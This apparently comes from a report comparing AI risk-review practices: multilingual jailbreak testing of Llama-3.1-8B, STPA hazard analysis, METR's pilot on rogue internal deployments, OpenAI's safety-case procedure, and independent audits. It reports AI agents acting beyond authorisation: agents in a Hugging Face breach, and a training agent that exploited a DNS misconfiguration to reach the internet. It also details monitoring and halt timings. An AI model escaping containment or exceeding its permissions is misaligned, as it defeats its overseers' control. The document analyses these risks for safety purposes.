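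Gaikwad looked for such a gap in AI by machine-translating 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into five other languages. Gaikwad tested the requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and used another AI model to judge whether its answers were safe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. The table shows the number of unsafe answers to the other 75.

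| Language | Standard requests (50) | Requests with added context (25) | Total (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translated prompts (9.3%) and to none of the English ones (p = 0.0013). The figures for single languages are very uncertain. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers that produced the 24% rate for Yoruba requests with context. Some of the unsafe answers may also reflect errors by the translator or the judge.

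The experiment is good evidence that an English test can miss failures in other languages. It is much weaker evidence for using people from other settings, because no such people took part. All 75 requests came from the original English list, so the experiment also couldn't have found a new type of harm. Some other research that Gaikwad cites comes closer. For UbuntuGuard, 155 African specialists wrote the questions, and the researchers found that English-centred benchmarks make models look safer in other languages than they are. MM-ART, another method, found up to 195% more failures in long non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. But MM-ART is automated, which suggests that a program can search a new language quite well once somebody sets it to that language.

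Gaikwad accepts this and wants companies to measure how well they search a known list separately from how quickly they add harms that nobody had catalogued. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found harms specific to other settings as often as evaluators from those settings do, but reports no such trial.

The experiment took about two hours on a personal computer. Recruiting people costs much more, and Gaikwad wants benchmark funders to budget for it every year. Whether recruits reveal structural risks depends largely on what the company asks them to do. A nurse may know that doctors on the night shift approve whatever the system suggests. If the company asks her to make a chatbot misbehave, she may get sensible answers all day. The company would learn more by asking her what reviewers should worry about. A company that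 only translates its old prompts into more languages will have a longer checklist but still be testing for the same risks.

### Structured hazard analysis

An accident can happen even if every part of a system works as intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers (people, organisations or programs), each of which acts on something and gets feedback about it. They then ask when an action, or a failure to act, would be unsafe, and what might lead a controller to make that mistake.

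*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. It turns each hazard into a rule by stating the hazard's opposite. One of these rules is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the abilities and independence of the model in use.

Reviewers can apply the same steps to the slow transfer of decisions to machines. The table uses an invented hospital where an AI system recommends which patients to send home.

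| Step | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Name the losses | Patients come to harm, and the hospital can no longer decide for itself how to treat them |
| Name the hazard | The hospital relies on the system for decisions that its staff can't check or make |
| Turn the hazard into a rule | Enough staff must always be able to check and make those decisions |
| Draw who controls what | Managers set doctors' hours, doctors approve or overrule the system, and the developer updates it; managers see costs and how often doctors overrule |
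| Look for unsafe actions | Managers give doctors less time per patient because they rarely overrule the system |
| Explain how this could happen | With less time, doctors overrule even less often; managers conclude that the system is accurate and cut the time again |

After a few rounds of this, the doctors almost never overrule the system, and the younger ones have never made the decision alone. Nobody has broken a rule, and the model may not have changed at all. The analysis also shows that the managers are relying on a misleading number. They could instead give the doctors 20 deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. A drop from 18 last year to nine this year would be a clear warning. The hospital would then have a causal path for a vague worry about dependence, a way to test it, and managers responsible for the result.

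Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety argument for a hypothetical AI agent working inside a developer. He found that it could identify causes that less structured methods might miss, and suggested using it to check for gaps in existing tests and thresholds. This result is encouraging but comes from only one scenario. A proper comparison would have several teams analyse the same system, half using STPA and half brainstorming as usual, and then compare their lists. No such trial on AI appears to exist. Both applications also concern loss of control over particular AI systems, which is easier to diagram than thousands of institutions changing at once.

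STPA would be new to most AI companies. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the leading developers didn't describe any structured method for identifying hazards in detail. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. STPA mainly requires time from skilled analysts, because they need to learn how a hospital or ministry really operates. A developer may need its customers' help with that.

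The method can also miss many risks if analysts draw the system too narrowly. If they include only the developer's computers and staff, they may find dozens of ways for a model to escape but none for a hospital to become dependent on it. The method becomes a checklist if the company copies last year's diagram for each new model. Redrawing the diagram takes longer, but it can reveal changes in who controls what, which reviewers of structural risks need to notice.

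### Assessing a whole company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16. METR examined the companies' internal use of AI and didn't tie the work to any release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

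METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful things they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially in the following months.

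The July breach of Hugging Face makes that judgement look reasonable. OpenAI had started those agents, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment, but they worked together on things nobody had authorised. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what they were doing.

METR chose to study misalignment in agents that developers use internally before the pilot began, so the pilot wasn't an open search for new dangers. It did make a vague worry much easier to discuss. For instance, a company can see that better monitoring would reduce the agents' opportunity to cause harm even if their abilities keep growing. The report left out misuse by criminals, harm to ordinary users, and structural risks such as the concentration of power or hospitals' dependence on AI.

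METR could study at least one structural risk with much the same access. It already asks how the companies use AI, so it could also ask which decisions their staff still make themselves, and whether anyone could take back the decisions handed to AI. Repeated assessments are well suited to tracking slow changes, because METR could compare answers from year to year. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

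The pilot also had limits that could particularly disadvantage hard-to-state risks. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and all could remove such information. METR writes that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". This is an understandable way to keep companies involved, but an early warning about a structural risk would probably be neither, because such risks are hard to prove and METR's core question was about something else.

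The pilot took a lot of people's time. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one, and the companies' staff put substantial effort into a process that had no template. A second round should take less time, but a fixed template would also make it easier to keep asking only the first round's questions.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a report in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about using them for advanced AI as still "nascent".

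Safety cases could help with hard-to-state risks because the developer has to persuade reviewers that the system is safe. A reviewer with a vague worry then only has to point out a gap in the developer's argument, whereas in an ordinary review they would have to show that what worries them is dangerous.

In its September training guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, it published its wider account of how it manages risk. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that account, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. Reviewers evaluate the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop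 training or withhold the release.

The September guidelines include a procedure for challenging a safety case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that someone from another team writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. This gives them more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release.

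Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that agents in training can't reach the internet. A good dissenter would ask for a list of every route by which data can leave the training computers, and for evidence that each one is closed. On September 20, an OpenAI agent found an open route when it used a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

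The same incident shows how a true statement can depend on an unstated assumption. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A misbehaving model would be stopped that quickly only if somebody gave the order at once, a condition that a reader of a safety case might miss. In September, the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's systems now halt the work automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, but a person may still have to decide whether to halt it for other kinds of misbehaviour.

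A safety case for the invented hospital could have a similar fault. Its author might write that a doctor approves every decision, and attach a log of 10,000 approvals. The log would look the same if the doctors had stopped reading the recommendations. A dissenter should therefore ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. If so, the developer needs different evidence, such as the exercise with wrong recommendations.

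Asking a dissenter to attack a safety case brings in structural risks, such as society's dependence on AI, only if the company includes those risks in the case's main claim. OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment during training, containment and monitoring. A dissenter could challenge all three thoroughly without raising society's dependence on AI, because even a perfectly contained training run can lead to a product that hospitals come to depend on.

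Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, worries that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on the tests. This is a good reason to publish the evidence behind a safety case along with its conclusion.

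OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of its dissenting reports, so outsiders can't tell whether they have uncovered a new danger. The procedure takes time from a second team and several senior leaders, and a successful objection can delay an expensive training run, so everyone involved has a reason to reuse an argument that passed last time. A dissenter who receives the same argument every month may well start sending back the same objections.

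### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest and least tested of the five practices. Independent experts would verify AI developers' safety claims and judge their practices against company policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would need to interview staff and have access to the models' internal workings and to records of how the company is run and uses its computing power.

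The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

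Brundage and colleagues divide the risks into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena". Structural risks fit most naturally in the last category, but the main examples given there are addiction to AI and chatbots that facilitate self-harm, both of which have identifiable victims. A gradual loss of human influence could fit there too, but an auditor would have to decide to include it.

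The standards that auditors apply may discourage attention to hard-to-state risks. If a company's policy, the law and the rest of the industry don't address dependence, an auditor who compares the company with them will find no fault. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should be able to set their own criteria and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge, which would help. But they also want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible, so that different audits are comparable. This might work against the first proposal because it favours questions that a program can answer.

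The paper warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". It proposes a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit public companies. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry, and find ways to depend less on payment from the companies they audit. An auditor who needs next year's contract will probably be more comfortable reporting a missing security patch than a speculative concern about the company's effect on hospitals.

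Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for groups that could carry out audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they know the work well but also have an interest in more of it. The full scheme would be expensive because it combines periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring, and there are no results from it to weigh against that cost. Some of the necessary rules may come from the states. In September 2026, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to support independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors.

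### How to compare them

AI companies could compare these practices on incidents that the public hasn't heard about. A company would give its documents from before an incident to several outside teams, each using a different practice for the same number of hours. It would then check which teams named the danger that later occurred. It would also need to count the other dangers each team named, because a team that listed 500 would probably include the right one.

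Testing review practices against incident records would favour practices that are good at predicting sudden failures, since those are the failures the records contain. To test the practices on slow harms, researchers would need an older case whose outcome is already clear, such as pilots getting less practice at flying by hand as autopilots improve. They would also need reviewers who don't know the outcome, and such reviewers may be hard to find.
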